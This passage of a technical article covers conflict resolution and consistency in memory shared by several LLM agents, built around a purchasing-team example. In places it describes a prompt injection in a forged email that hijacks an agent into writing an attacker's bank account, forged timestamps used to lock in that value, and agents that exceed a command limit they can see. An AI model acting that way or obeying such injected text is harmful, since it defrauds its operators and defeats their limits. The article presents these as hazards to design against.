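# Conflict resolution and consistency in memory shared by multiple AI agents

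## What shared agent memory is and how it goes wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by calling tools, for example to read a file, search the web or send a payment, and uses each result to choose its next step. Developers now often run several agents at once on the same job, and these agents need a place to record what they have found and what remains to be done. This shared memory is a store of entries that several agents or tools can read and write, and it may be a database, a folder of files or a search index. An entry is one addressable item, such as a fact, a list or a counter. A writer is any agent, tool or person that can change an entry.

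*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep state between tasks. This state includes remembered facts, user preferences and reusable procedures, as well as ledgers of open tasks, permissions, credentials and provenance (who wrote an entry, when, and from what sources). Much of it can affect what an agent is allowed to do, since a stored permission or preference can license its next action. Errors in shared memory can also spread. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger et al., 2026) gives the example of a support agent whose change to a customer's billing record alters a planning agent's schedule, an analytics dashboard and a compliance audit trail. Many memory products are not designed to handle such interactions. According to *S-Bus* (2026), systems such as Letta, Zep and Mem0 assume that each item has a single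 writer, and they offer no transactions across agents.

### A purchasing team

For example, a company's purchasing team might have five members. An intake agent reads email from suppliers, a research agent reads the web, and a payments agent sends money. The accounting tool is an ordinary program that posts invoices, and a human clerk handles whatever needs a person. They share four memory entries.

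| Entry | Form | How writers change it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's bank account | One value | Replace it |
| Case notes | A growing list | Add to it, never delete |
| Approved suppliers | A set | Add and remove members |
| Budget left | A number | Subtract spending, add refunds |

The budget carries an invariant, a condition that the stored state must always satisfy: it may never fall below zero.

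### Read, generate, write

In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) describes an agent's work on shared memory as a cycle of three phases. The agent reads some entries, uses the model to generate reasoning and planned changes from them, and then writes. Nothing locks the entries during the generate phase, and rechecking them takes significant work.

Ordinary software goes through the same cycle, but faster. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts model inference at seconds to minutes and a simple tool call at milliseconds. For a rough calculation, suppose that other writers change an entry at random moments, on average $\lambda$ times a second, and that $T$ seconds pass between a read and the write that follows. The chance that the entry has changed in between is $1 - e^{-\lambda T}$. If an entry changes once every ten minutes on average, it changes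 during about one in 120,000 attempts by a program that needs five milliseconds, and during 18% of attempts by an agent that generates for two minutes. If the agent relies on ten such entries that change independently, the chance that at least one is out of date when it writes is 86%.

Agents tend to rely on many entries. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that agents search entire code repositories and list everything on a cluster before acting. Once an agent reads a value, the value stays in its context, the running text from which the model works. The model treats that value as current until something triggers a new read or notifies it of the change. In their tests on ten workloads with heavy contention, agents without coordination finished correctly in only 13% of trials. Error rates are much lower under lighter contention. Khan found output based on outdated values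 at rates of 1%, 35% and 100% on three workloads, but designed the workloads with the lowest and highest rates to be extreme cases.

### Two ways to go wrong

At 10:00:00 the payments agent reads the supplier's bank account, which ends in 4471, and starts to prepare a transfer. At 10:00:40 the clerk, who has just spoken to the supplier by phone, replaces the account with one ending in 9020. At 10:01:30 the payments agent sends the money to 4471. This is a stale read, in which an agent acts on a value that another writer has replaced since the agent read it. The store held the right account from 10:00:40 onwards, so inspecting it afterwards would not reveal the mistaken payment.

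A lost update damages the store itself. Suppose the budget is 10,000, and both the payments agent and the accounting tool read it. The accounting tool posts an invoice for 3,000 and writes 7,000. The payments agent, still working from the 10,000 it read, then commits to an order for 4,000 and writes 6,000. The team has 3,000 left, but the store shows 6,000 because the second write silently overwrote the first. An order for 5,000 now passes the budget check, and the stored figure drops to 1,000. The invariant appears to hold, but the team is 2,000 over budget.

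The two entries involve different kinds of write, which Lyu and colleagues define. Setting a bank account is a *blind write*. The new value does not depend on the old one, so repeating the write does no harm. Subtracting from a budget is a *read-modify-write*, so repeating it after a network error subtracts the amount twice.

Lost updates also happen in practice. In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026), Meiklejohn recounts how two instances of the coding agent Claude Code each created a database migration numbered 267, with different contents, and the second file overwrote the first without warning. Khan reproduced another lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

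Agents can also conflict without changing the same entry. Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on a live cluster of servers where a faulty update had left three services on a bad software image. One agent had to find and repair every affected service. The other had to create a trial copy of one of those services, using the image that service was running. The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed. At 4.5 seconds the other agent read the bad image, and at 6.1 seconds it created the copy from it. At 8.2 seconds the repair agent fixed the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was still on the bad image, ready to receive customers' traffic at the next release. The result would have been correct if the agents had run one after the other, in either order.

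### The four hazards, and how common they are

Yang and colleagues argued at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, that many failures developers blame on poor communication between agents are failures of concurrency control. Databases use concurrency control to manage overlapping reads and writes. The hazards they list include stale reads, lost updates and two that involve messages.

In a *stale correction*, one agent broadcasts a plan, another sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. For example, the research agent might propose buying from a certain supplier and the clerk might veto it, but the payments agent starts placing the order before the veto reaches it. In *action-message desynchronization*, a message describes a state that an action has since changed. For example, the intake agent correctly reports that 3,000 remains for an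 order, but the accounting tool spends the money before the payments agent acts on the report. Both problems resemble a stale read, except that the outdated value arrives in a message. Yang and colleagues analyse the stale correction this way because they count a mailbox that other agents can write to as part of the shared state.

The case for the mechanism is strong, but the case for how often it occurs is weaker because the paper's figures come from other studies, most of which measured something else. The failure rates of 41% to 86.7% for multi-agent systems come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which examined seven frameworks running on models that are now old. The 36.9% for "inter-agent misalignment" matches the figure that *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports for a category in the same study. Yang and colleagues attribute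 that category to stale reads and inconsistent state. According to Khan, however, the study's taxonomy records failures of reasoning and coordination, such as repeated steps, and largely lacks concurrency failures because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared state.

In *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which each agent holds one part of a problem's data, agents submitted an answer too early in 37.2% of all classified runs, including successful ones, and failed to agree in 29.9%. Yang and colleagues add the two figures and mistakenly report the total, 67.1%, as a share of failures. The total also counts 67 runs twice because they showed both faults. Counting each affected run once gives 135 out of about 300, or 45%. Liu and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the ICML paper, attribute the bottleneck to the agents' reasoning when they combine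 what they have gathered. Their agents work in synchronized rounds on data that does not change, so the hazards described here are unlikely to arise.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tests this more closely by giving each coding agent its own working copy of the code and merging the results. Yang and colleagues cite a score of 63.3% for this arrangement, against 55.5% for agents in a common workspace and 57.2% for a single agent. The way agents shared state did affect the score, and the team without isolation did slightly worse than one agent alone. It remains unknown what share of failures in deployed teams comes from how agents share state, and Khan calls the search for production traces an open research question.

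### Copies of the memory

So far the purchasing team has had one store. Many systems keep several copies of their store, called replicas, on different machines or with different agents, so that work can continue when a connection fails. The clerk's laptop might hold a replica for use on the train.

With replicas, two writers can change the same entry without either being careless. Two writes are concurrent when neither writer knew of the other's write, even if they happened hours apart. If the clerk edits the approved suppliers offline at nine and the intake agent edits them at the office at eleven, the writes are concurrent as long as the clerk's laptop has not exchanged data in between. Once the laptop reconnects, the replicas need a rule for combining the two writes. Convergence means that replicas that have received the same writes hold the same state.

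In the position paper *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (March 2026), Yu, Ni and colleagues compare agents' memory to the architecture of a computer. They distinguish shared memory, one pool open to all agents, from distributed memory, in which each agent owns a store and synchronizes selectively. Most real systems mix the two. They also sort what an agent handles into three layers: input and output, a small and fast cache that includes the model's current context, and a large, slow memory for long-term storage. In this scheme, the account number in the payments agent's context is a cached copy, so it can go stale even when the team has only one central store.

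Yu and colleagues identify two missing protocols. One would let agents reuse each other's cached results, and the other would standardize memory access, including who may read or write and whether the unit is a document, a record or something smaller. They divide consistency into two problems: when and in what order a write becomes visible to other agents, and how a reader should reconcile conflicting versions. Computer architects have precise models for the order in which writes become visible. Reconciling is harder for agents because entries stored in different places can conflict in meaning. For example, a case note may record a supplier's bankruptcy while the approved set still lists the supplier. In March, Yu and colleagues wrote that nobody had formally defined consistency for such memory. Khan's June paper provides a machine-checked hierarchy of guarantees, mainly for a model with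 a single store.

### A ladder of faults

Each problem in this list requires more of a design than the one before it. A writer is "honest" here if it follows the store's rules and no attacker controls it.

1. Delay or crash. The accounting tool posts an invoice and stops before it reduces the budget.
2. An honest writer with old data. The payments agent uses an account number that the clerk has replaced.
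3. An honest writer who is wrong. The research agent confuses two companies with similar names and approves the wrong one. Its data is fresh and its conclusion is false. This is a faulty writer.
4. An authenticated writer who lies. Instructions hidden in an email take over the intake agent, which then writes an attacker's account number under its own valid credentials. This is an adversarial writer.
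5. A replica that lies. A compromised machine shows the clerk one account number and the payments agent another, presenting both as the same entry. Distributed-systems researchers call this equivocation.

Lying writers and lying replicas are Byzantine faults, meaning arbitrary misbehaviour by a participant, including lying and colluding. Meiklejohn also counts hallucination as a Byzantine fault because a hallucinating agent produces wrong output while appearing to work normally. That is a fair description, but the ladder separates hallucination from lying because they need different defences. Ding and colleagues point to Byzantine agreement protocols for teams in which some members may be faulty or adversarial. Such a protocol can stop a dishonest replica from showing different entries to different readers, but it would still store the research agent's honest mistake on every machine.

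### Agreement, preservation and truth

A team wants the copies of its memory to match, no writes to be lost, and the contents to be true. Meeting one of these goals does not guarantee the others. After the lost update on the budget, for example, every copy may show 6,000 even though one write is gone.

The harder case begins with a forged email, written in the supplier's usual style, that announces a new bank account. The intake agent, working as intended, adds a case note quoting the email and replaces the account number, while the store keeps the previous number in its history. No other writer changes the entry, so there is no conflict. Both writes reach every replica, so all the replicas show the same number and no data is lost, but the next payment goes to a thief's account.

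Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026) argue in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that convergence "says nothing about correctness", and that agreement protocols settle which write comes first but not which claim is true. Yang and colleagues make a similar objection to designs that promise only that replicas will eventually match, since a rule that spans several entries can break while an agent reasons from outdated ones. A store can keep the recorded budget above zero by doing arithmetic on its own contents, but learning who owns the bank account takes evidence from outside the store, such as the clerk's phone call to a number that did not come from the email.

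## Deciding which entries can be written without coordination

Before choosing the rules for an entry in shared memory, a designer should write down its invariant, its permitted writers, the worst fault it must survive, and how the harm from a wrong value compares with the harm from a delayed one. If the entry is a bank account number, a wrong value can lose a whole payment, while a day's delay costs a late fee at most. Delay is worse for a case note that warns of a supplier's bankruptcy, because an agent may place an order before the warning arrives, whereas anyone can correct a mistaken note with a later one.

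Delay matters because coordination, the usual protection for an entry, makes a writer wait to hear from other writers or replicas before its write can complete. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* that if servers in Virginia and Oregon must agree on every change to an item, they can change it only about 12 times a second. Agents write less often than that, but an agent that coordinates may wait minutes for another to finish generating. Coordination also stops when a connection fails, so the clerk on the train could not add a note. Two theoretical results identify the work that can safely go ahead without coordination.

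### The CALM theorem

A task needs no coordination if new information can add to its answers but never invalidate one. Suppose the payments agent checks whether any case note reports that a supplier is bankrupt. If its replica holds such a note, the answer is yes, and no later note can change that answer. If its replica holds none, the answer is no only provisionally, because the clerk's laptop may hold a note it has not sent. The agent can be sure only after hearing from everyone who could have written one.

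Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, state this precisely. Let $P(S)$ be the set of outputs that a program $P$ produces from a set of inputs $S$. The program is monotonic if

$$S \subseteq T \implies P(S) \subseteq P(T).$$

The CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity") holds that a program can run consistently on several machines without coordination exactly when it is monotonic. A program is consistent here if it produces the same outputs whatever order its inputs arrive in. In the proof by Ameloot and colleagues, a program requires coordination if its machines must exchange messages however the data is spread among them. This includes the case where one machine already holds all the data, because it must still check with the others that nothing is missing.

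*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) lists three common signs that a task is not monotonic. The task's output may order concurrent events, choose among competing values, or rule out an input that has not yet arrived. Deciding which of two bank accounts is current means choosing among competing values, and concluding that "no note reports a bankruptcy" rules out a note that may still arrive.

### Invariant confluence

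Bailis and colleagues test the stored state instead. In their model, each replica accepts writes on its own, checks the invariant against its own copy, and merges with the other replicas later. A set of operations is *invariant confluent* if merging two valid states always gives a valid state. Writing $I(D)$ for "state $D$ satisfies the invariant" and $\sqcup$ for the merge, the condition is

$$I(D_1 \sqcup D_2) \text{ is true}$$

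for every pair of states $D_1$ and $D_2$ that the operations can reach from a common starting state while keeping the invariant at every step. Bailis and colleagues prove that a system can keep all its replicas valid, available and convergent without coordination exactly when this condition holds. If it fails, some pair of writes is safe separately and unsafe together. A replica that has lost its connection cannot tell whether the other half of the pair is happening elsewhere.

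Whether a write needs coordination depends on the operation as well as the invariant. Any replica can safely add to a number that has a lower limit, but not subtract from it. A rule that identifiers must be unique needs coordination if writers pick specific values, but not if any unused value will do, because each replica can draw from its own range. Separate ranges would have stopped the two instances of Claude Code from both creating migration 267, though they would not have settled which migration should run first. In TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier, 10 of the 12 invariants can be maintained without coordination. The other two require consecutive order numbers.

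### How the two tests differ

CALM concerns the answers a program gives, while invariant confluence concerns only whether the stored state obeys the listed rules, so an entry can pass one test and fail the other. If the team records its spending as a growing list of approved purchases, the list is monotonic and every replica ends up with the same one, but the purchases may add up to more than the budget. The bank account entry can pass invariant confluence and fail CALM. If the only rule is that each supplier has one well-formed account number, any merge that keeps one of two competing numbers obeys it, but the answer "4471" still has to be withdrawn when 9020 arrives.

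In 2014, Bailis and colleagues left open exactly how the tests are related. Hellerstein has since shown that invariant confluence is a special case of a broader form of monotonicity, in which a specification may permit several outputs for the same input. For any two permitted outputs, some permitted output must include both. If two agents each approve 60 from a budget of 100, a valid state can include either approval but not both, so the budget fails this requirement.

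A designer can use invariant confluence to determine which writes a replica can accept alone, and CALM to determine which conclusions an agent can act on before it has heard from everyone.

### Notes, suppliers and bank accounts

Case notes pass both tests as long as writers only add them, because combining two valid lists of notes gives another valid list. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, applies CALM to a travel-planning experiment by Ou, Vaduguru and Fried in which agents shared an append-only notebook. The notebook reduced hallucination errors by 18%, and Meiklejohn argues that it worked without heavy coordination because agents never retracted an entry. This explanation follows from the theorem, but the experiment does not test it, because no group of agents used an editable notebook.

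The list of approved suppliers is harder to handle, since writers also remove members. A common remedy, which Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate with Amazon's shopping cart, is to keep one set of additions and another of removals. Both sets only grow, so each replica can accept additions and removals without coordinating with the others. Reading the list is less safe, because a supplier is approved only if it has been added and not removed, and a removal still on the clerk's laptop can make the result wrong.

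The same problem arises with shopping carts at checkout, when an order may arrive before the customer's last changes. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe one solution, in which the checkout request lists every change the customer made and each replica waits until it has processed them all. This works because the customer's browser has a record of those changes. The payments agent has no such record of what the clerk did on the train, so it has to check with the clerk's replica before it orders.

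The set can also fail because a rule links it to another entry. Suppose every open order must name an approved supplier. The clerk removes a supplier that has no open orders, while the payments agent places an order with that supplier on another replica. Each replica is valid on its own, but once they merge, the order names a supplier that is no longer approved. Bailis and colleagues show that such a removal is safe if it also deletes everything that refers to the removed item, which here means cancelling the order. Checking each entry separately would miss this conflict. Yang and colleagues argue that teams of agents often rely on rules that link entries.

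Setting a bank account number is an assignment, and assignments are not monotonic. One way to avoid competing values is to let only one writer set each value. If only the clerk may replace an account number, the clerk can do so without coordinating with other writers. But the payments agent still needs the latest number, and Bailis and colleagues note that a system cannot guarantee up-to-date reads without coordination.

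### Dividing the budget

Suppose 100 remains in the budget. The payments agent approves a purchase of 60 on one replica, and the accounting tool approves another 60 on a second. Each replica shows a valid balance of 40. When they merge, a counter that keeps both subtractions shows

$$100 - 60 - 60 = -20.$$

In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) proves that agents that each check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. The budget can be overspent even when no write is lost, so this is a different fault from a lost update.

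The team can restore safety by dividing the budget in advance. If the payments agent and the accounting tool each receive an allowance of 50 and never exceed it, they cannot spend more than 100 between them, even when they are out of contact. Databases have long used this method, known as escrow. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, turn it into a replicated counter. Each replica $i$ may spend

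$$h_i = c_i + r_i - g_i - u_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the money added at that replica, $r_i$ is the allowance received from other replicas, $g_i$ is the allowance given away, and $u_i$ is what the replica has already spent. Only replica $i$ can give away or spend its own allowance, so it always knows $g_i$ and $u_i$. It may not yet have heard about a transfer from another replica, but that only makes its estimate too low. Refunds increase $c_i$ and need no coordination.

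Separate allowances become a problem when the payments agent needs 60 but holds only 50. It can refuse the purchase or ask the accounting tool to transfer 10. The transfer requires coordination for this one purchase, and if the accounting tool is unreachable, the purchase must wait even though the full 100 is unspent. Smaller allowances make such shortfalls more common. With five holders of 20 each, a purchase of 60 would use up three holders' entire allowances.

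An allowance also needs protection when its holder runs work in parallel. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested concurrent agents that drew on one budget. They overspent in all 30 trials without a lock and in none of the 30 trials with a properly locked counter. The code that divides a budget needs checks too. *Concordat* (2026), a library for coordinating agents, moves part of a parent agent's budget to a child when the parent hands over work. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount to a child.

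Heng compared several ways to enforce a limit of 20 command runs on a team of three agents. Ordinary teams exceeded it in all five trials, making between 57 and 72 runs. Showing teams a live count lowered the median from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still exceeded the limit. No team exceeded it when the software refused the 21st run, or when the software split the limit, giving 14 runs to the agent doing the work and 6 to the agent checking it.

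These were small trials on one task with one model, and concurrency probably did not cause all of the extra runs. Three agents that each checked the count before every command could exceed the limit by at most two runs, so many of the extra runs probably came from agents that ignored the limit. Either way, the store has to enforce the limit, because agents may exceed it even when they can see it.

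### Facts in ordinary language

Suppose the team is buying a support contract for the company's stock system. The research agent notes that the system "uses PostgreSQL", and the intake agent concurrently notes that it "uses DynamoDB", a different database. Merging the notes produces a valid list, but the team does not know which contract to buy. The store cannot easily detect whether the notes conflict, since the system might use both databases or have moved from one to the other.

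Invariant confluence requires a rule that a program can evaluate, and "the notes must not contradict each other" is hard to turn into one. When developers cannot state their invariants, Bailis and colleagues recommend making all transactions behave as if they ran one after another. This does not help if an agent fails to notice that its note contradicts an earlier one. In 180 trials with *S-Bus*, several agents wrote to one shared text. A language model acting as judge found contradictions in 100% of the results when the store kept every contribution, and in 85.6% when later writes overwrote earlier ones, which removed some contradictions only by deleting agents' work.

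The team could store "database used by the stock system" as a separate entry with one value, which would make the conflict visible. It could also store each statement as a claim, recording who made it and what source they cited. The claim "The research agent reported PostgreSQL, citing the system's manual" remains true whatever other agents report, so agents can add such claims without coordinating. Someone must still decide which claim to believe before the team buys.

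### Several rules in one store

A single purchase may add a note, check a supplier, spend from the budget and read a bank account. Applying the strictest rule to all of these would stop the clerk from adding notes offline, while applying the loosest would let the team overspend. Bailis and colleagues found a similar mix of operations in the TPC-C benchmark. Their system coordinated only to assign each order's number, and did so on a single server. It processed 12.7 million orders a second on 200 servers, 25 times the previous best result.

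*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) suggests that such mixtures are common. In that study, a language model classified 13,417 occupational tasks and labelled 42% of them monotonic when several agents share the work. The labels are based on task descriptions, so they are only a rough guide to what agents do in practice.

When an entry fails a test, the team can also repair mistakes afterwards. Hellerstein and Alvaro give the example of a shop that sells an item it no longer has, then sends the customer an apology and a coupon. The purchasing team could cancel an order that exceeds its budget, but it may never recover money sent to a thief. Its four entries might therefore have the following requirements.

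| Entry | Invariant | Permitted writers | Worst fault to survive | Wrong or delayed? | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's bank account | One current number, confirmed by the clerk | Clerk; the intake agent may only propose | A replica that shows different numbers to different readers | Wrong is far worse | Before every payment, to get the latest number |
| Case notes | No note changes or disappears | All five members | A hijacked agent that adds false notes | Delayed is usually worse | None to add a note; needed before relying on the absence of one |
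| Approved suppliers | Every open order names an approved supplier | Intake agent, research agent, clerk | A hijacked agent that approves a fraudulent supplier | Wrong is worse | None to record a change; needed before placing an order |
| Budget left | Never below zero | Payments agent, accounting tool; the clerk sets allowances | A crash or network error that leads to a repeated subtraction | Similar, if the team can cancel orders | None within an allowance; needed to transfer one |

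## Keeping the newest value

If two members of the purchasing team write different numbers to the bank account entry, the store needs a rule for choosing one. Under last-writer-wins, it keeps the value with the highest timestamp and discards the others. No writer has to wait for another, so the clerk can still write from the train. Every replica ends up with the same number, but that number can be the old one.

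### The algorithm

*The Maintenance of Duplicate Databases* (Johnson and Thomas, 1975) sets out the rule for a database of user accounts on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Each site that checked logins held its own copy. A write goes through four steps.

1. Stamp. The site that accepts the write attaches a pair $(T, D)$, where $T$ is the time on its clock and $D$ is its own identifier. It then sends the write to the other sites.
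2. Compare. Each site compares the stamp on the incoming write with the stamp on the value it already holds.
3. Break ties. The stamp $(T_1, D_1)$ is newer than $(T_2, D_2)$ if $T_1 > T_2$, or if $T_1 = T_2$ and $D_1 > D_2$. The order of the identifiers is arbitrary, but all sites must use the same one.
4. Discard. The site keeps the newer value with its stamp and throws the other away.

No site may give two of its own writes the same time, so exactly one write in any set has the highest stamp. Replicas that have received the whole set therefore converge on that write, whatever order the writes arrived in and however often the network repeated them.

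Other tie-breaks work as long as every replica applies the same one. In Cassandra, a replicated database, a deletion beats any other write with the same stamp, according to DataStax's *Query timestamps in Cassandra drivers*. If neither write is a deletion, the value that sorts later wins, so 9020 would beat 4471 because 9 sorts after 4.

Deletions need stamps as well. If a replica erased an entry, an older write still on its way from another site would bring the entry back. Johnson and Thomas therefore mark the entry as deleted and keep the marker until every site has confirmed that it will send no more old writes.

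The rule is a common default because it is fast and simple. In *Jepsen Cassandra*, the database tester Kyle Kingsbury (aphyr) explains that Cassandra's developers chose it for performance. Tracking the causal order of writes typically requires a read before each write, and skipping that read cut round trips from two to one. Readers also get a single value, so developers have no conflicts to handle. The 2026 paper *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures* notes that a write can be lost before anyone has read it, even in a data structure classed as conflict-free.

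### When clocks disagree

Suppose the store lets both the intake agent and the clerk set account numbers. The agent finds 4471 on an old invoice and writes it to the entry. The clerk corrects it 100 milliseconds later, but the agent's clock runs 150 milliseconds fast.

| Write | True time | Clock error | Stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent writes 4471 | 0 ms | +150 ms | 150 |
| Clerk writes 9020 | 100 ms | 0 ms | 100 |

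Every replica ends up with 4471. If the agent's write reaches the clerk's replica before the clerk's correction, that replica discards the correction immediately. If the agent's write arrives afterwards, the clerk briefly sees 9020 before the entry goes back to 4471.

In general, suppose one write happens at true time $t_1$ on a clock with error $e_1$, and a later write happens at $t_2$ on a clock with error $e_2$. The later write loses if

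$$e_1 - e_2 > t_2 - t_1.$$

Here the clocks differ by 150 milliseconds and the writes are only 100 milliseconds apart. If the clerk had written 51 milliseconds later, the correction would have been kept.

Writers seldom change the same entry within a fraction of a second, so small clock errors rarely matter. In *The trouble with timestamps*, aphyr lists causes of larger errors: hardware faults that move a clock by days or centuries, virtual machines that disturb timekeeping, and servers that nobody has set up to synchronize their clocks. Correcting a fast clock can make it jump backwards, so the machine's next write may lose to one it made earlier. Johnson and Thomas acknowledged in 1975 that better clocks make such anomalies rarer but cannot eliminate them.

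### Old information with a new timestamp

Even with perfect clocks, a slow agent can overwrite a newer account number with an old one. At 10:00:00 the intake agent reads the supplier's whole record, including account 4471, to update the phone number. At 10:00:40 the clerk changes the account to 9020. At 10:01:30 the agent writes the whole record back with the new phone number and the old account. The agent's timestamp is correct and 50 seconds newer than the clerk's, so the system keeps 4471.

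The timestamp records when the agent wrote, but the agent had read the account number 90 seconds earlier. That gap is 600 times the clock error in the previous example. Stamping each write with the time of the read it was based on would preserve the clerk's correction here, but it would not prevent lost updates to the budget.

Johnson and Thomas excluded such calculations from the start. Their database accepted only assignments, because computing a new value from an old one would have required locks across the whole system. Thomas went further in *A Majority Consensus Approach* (1979), arguing that when two updates would together break a rule linking three values, the database must refuse one because the other has made its information obsolete. This refusal is half of his argument, and last-writer-wins alone leaves it out. According to the University of Washington lecture notes *Thomas’ Write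 Rule*, every product that accepts writes at several copies uses some variation of last-writer-wins, which got its other name from Thomas's article.

*S-Bus*, Khan's May 2026 paper on a system that checks for outdated reads, reports that when four agents wrote to one key at the same time under last-writer-wins, writes silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials. The paper gives this result in one sentence, and the section it cites for details describes a different study. In a better-documented experiment, four agents each made ten contributions to a single entry. Last-writer-wins kept 10 of the 40 in every trial, whereas checking and retrying kept all 40. As Khan points out, these counts follow from the design, since four agents write at each step and only one value can survive. They measure how much the rule discards when writes collide, but not how often writes collide in practice.

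### What agent frameworks do

Many agent frameworks keep shared memory in one store and order writes by when they arrive instead of by timestamp. This avoids conflicts between clocks that disagree, but a late write can still overwrite newer information.

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, runs an application as a graph of steps that share named values. By default, when a step returns a new value, it replaces the old one. LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE* explains that if two parallel steps return values for the same name, LangGraph stops with an error unless the developer has supplied a function, called a reducer, to combine them. LangGraph raises no error when a later step overwrites an earlier step's value.

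In June 2026, Khan found reports of this error in 34 code repositories outside LangChain's own. The count is a poor measure of how often writes collide, because silent overwrites produce no error message to search for. The error can also be a false alarm. In one reported case, it appeared when a parallel part of the graph had updated a different value.

The lost update in deer-flow, ByteDance's agent application, made users' to-do lists vanish when the agent finished running. A later step had returned a partial update with the to-do field set to `None`, Python's marker for no value, and LangGraph silently replaced the whole list with it. Khan reproduced the fault with two to-do items, which both disappeared but survived with a reducer that deer-flow's developers had written.

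The reducer then caused another failure because a LangChain component used in deer-flow declared the same to-do field with a different type, and the two definitions conflicted. Removing the reducer fixed the conflict but brought back the bug that lost the list. The lasting fix is for both components to share one definition of the field, including whether an absent value means "no change" or "erase the list".

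Letta, which began as the research system MemGPT, lets agents share blocks of text and edit them in three ways. According to Letta's guide *Shared memory*, inserting text is safe when several agents write at once, and replacing a passage is mostly safe because the edit fails if the passage has changed. Rewriting a whole block is last-writer-wins, meaning the latest rewrite overwrites earlier ones. Letta warns against simultaneous rewrites and recommends that one agent handle heavy edits while the others only insert.

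Agents may not follow that advice. In each of six rounds, Khan asked four agents on a Letta server to read a shared plan and append their next steps. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared, as would happen if only one survived each round. Either the agents rewrote the block instead of inserting text, or inserting is less safe than the guide indicates. Letta loaded the current block into each agent's context at every generation step, but this did not prevent the losses.

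Letta's *Shared memory*, a newer guide with the same title, describes another arrangement, in which cloud-hosted agents share files through Git, a version-control system. An agent must commit and push its changes before other agents can pull them. Git normally rejects a push that would discard commits the agent has not seen, so the agent has to deal with those commits first.

Anthropic's memory stores hold text documents that agents read and edit as files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes an optional check for updates made through the stores' programming interface. The caller sends a hash, a short fingerprint of the text it read, and the store applies the update only if the current text still matches. Without the hash, an update can overwrite another writer's work. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* said that several agents could work in one store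 "without overwriting each other". The documented protection is narrower, because the check is optional and agents normally write with ordinary file tools. The store saves a version after every change and keeps it for at least 30 days, so a person who notices a loss in time can restore the text.

### Forged timestamps

An adversarial writer can do far more damage if it can choose its own timestamps. Cassandra lets a client put any timestamp into a query, according to DataStax's *Query timestamps*, and the driver that connects programs to the database has sent client-generated timestamps by default since version 3.0.

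Suppose an attacker hijacks the intake agent and makes it write the attacker's account number with a stamp from the year 2099. The clerk notices and restores 9020, but the correction has a stamp from 2026, so every replica that has the forged write discards it. Any correction with an accurate stamp will fail the same way until 2099. Replicas that still hold 9020 will replace it when the forged write reaches them. The clerk could forge a later stamp, unless the attacker used the latest one the format can hold.

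A forged deletion can block an entry. As aphyr explains, a database may discard every write with a lower stamp than the deletion marker until it clears the marker, which can take days or weeks. A hijacked agent could use this to keep an honest supplier off the approved list.

The store can remove this power in several ways:

- The server can ignore the client's stamp and assign its own when the write arrives. This stops the forgery, but an edit that the clerk made offline at nine and uploaded at noon will then beat an office edit from eleven.
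- The server can reject any stamp too far ahead of its own clock. If the limit is one second, a forged stamp can block corrections for only about a second. Offline edits keep their original times.
- One coordinator can issue numbers from a counter that only goes up. aphyr considers this the safest option, though it is slow and fails when writers cannot reach the coordinator. Separate counters for separate entries reduce the load.

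All of these limits assume that the server is honest. A compromised server could still forge the stamps it issues.

### A liar who writes last

Accurate timestamps do not stop a hijacked agent from writing again. If the clerk restores 9020 at noon, the agent can write the attacker's number one second later and get an accurate, later timestamp. If it does this after every correction, the right number stays in the store for only one second at a time.

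Last-writer-wins compares only times, so any writer with permission to change an entry can override all the others by writing last. A research agent that has confused two companies can overwrite a correct answer in the same way. Better clocks cannot prevent either problem. The store must restrict who may write the entry or examine the evidence for each value, as Jlassi and colleagues do in a method they test against last-writer-wins.

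### Where the rule is good enough

Last-writer-wins suits entries where each write supplies a complete new value and losing a write does little harm. Entries with a single writer are the clearest case, because no other writer's work can be lost. *S-Bus* includes 600 trials in which each of four agents had its own entry. A language model judge rated every result coherent, whether or not the store checked for outdated reads.

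Even a single writer needs stamps that always increase. If only the clerk may set account numbers but does so from both a laptop and an office computer, the memory can keep an older number from the device whose clock is ahead and discard a newer one from the other. A counter shared by both devices would prevent this, but the laptop could not use it offline.

Keeping the newest value also works well for caches. If the team stores a copy of today's exchange rate and an older copy wins, an agent can fetch the rate again. A status field such as "payments agent: working" also works if the agent refreshes it every few seconds, since the next update will correct a wrong value. But if the payments agent sends money whenever the status is "approved", the next update may come too late to prevent a wrong payment.

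## Using causal order to find conflicting writes

If the clerk reads an account number and replaces it, the new number is a correction. If the clerk and the research agent each replace it without seeing the other's write, they disagree, and someone should look at both numbers. Last-writer-wins treats both cases the same way, because a timestamp shows when a writer wrote but not what the writer had seen. A store can distinguish them by recording what each writer had seen, which doesn't require accurate clocks.

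### Happens-before

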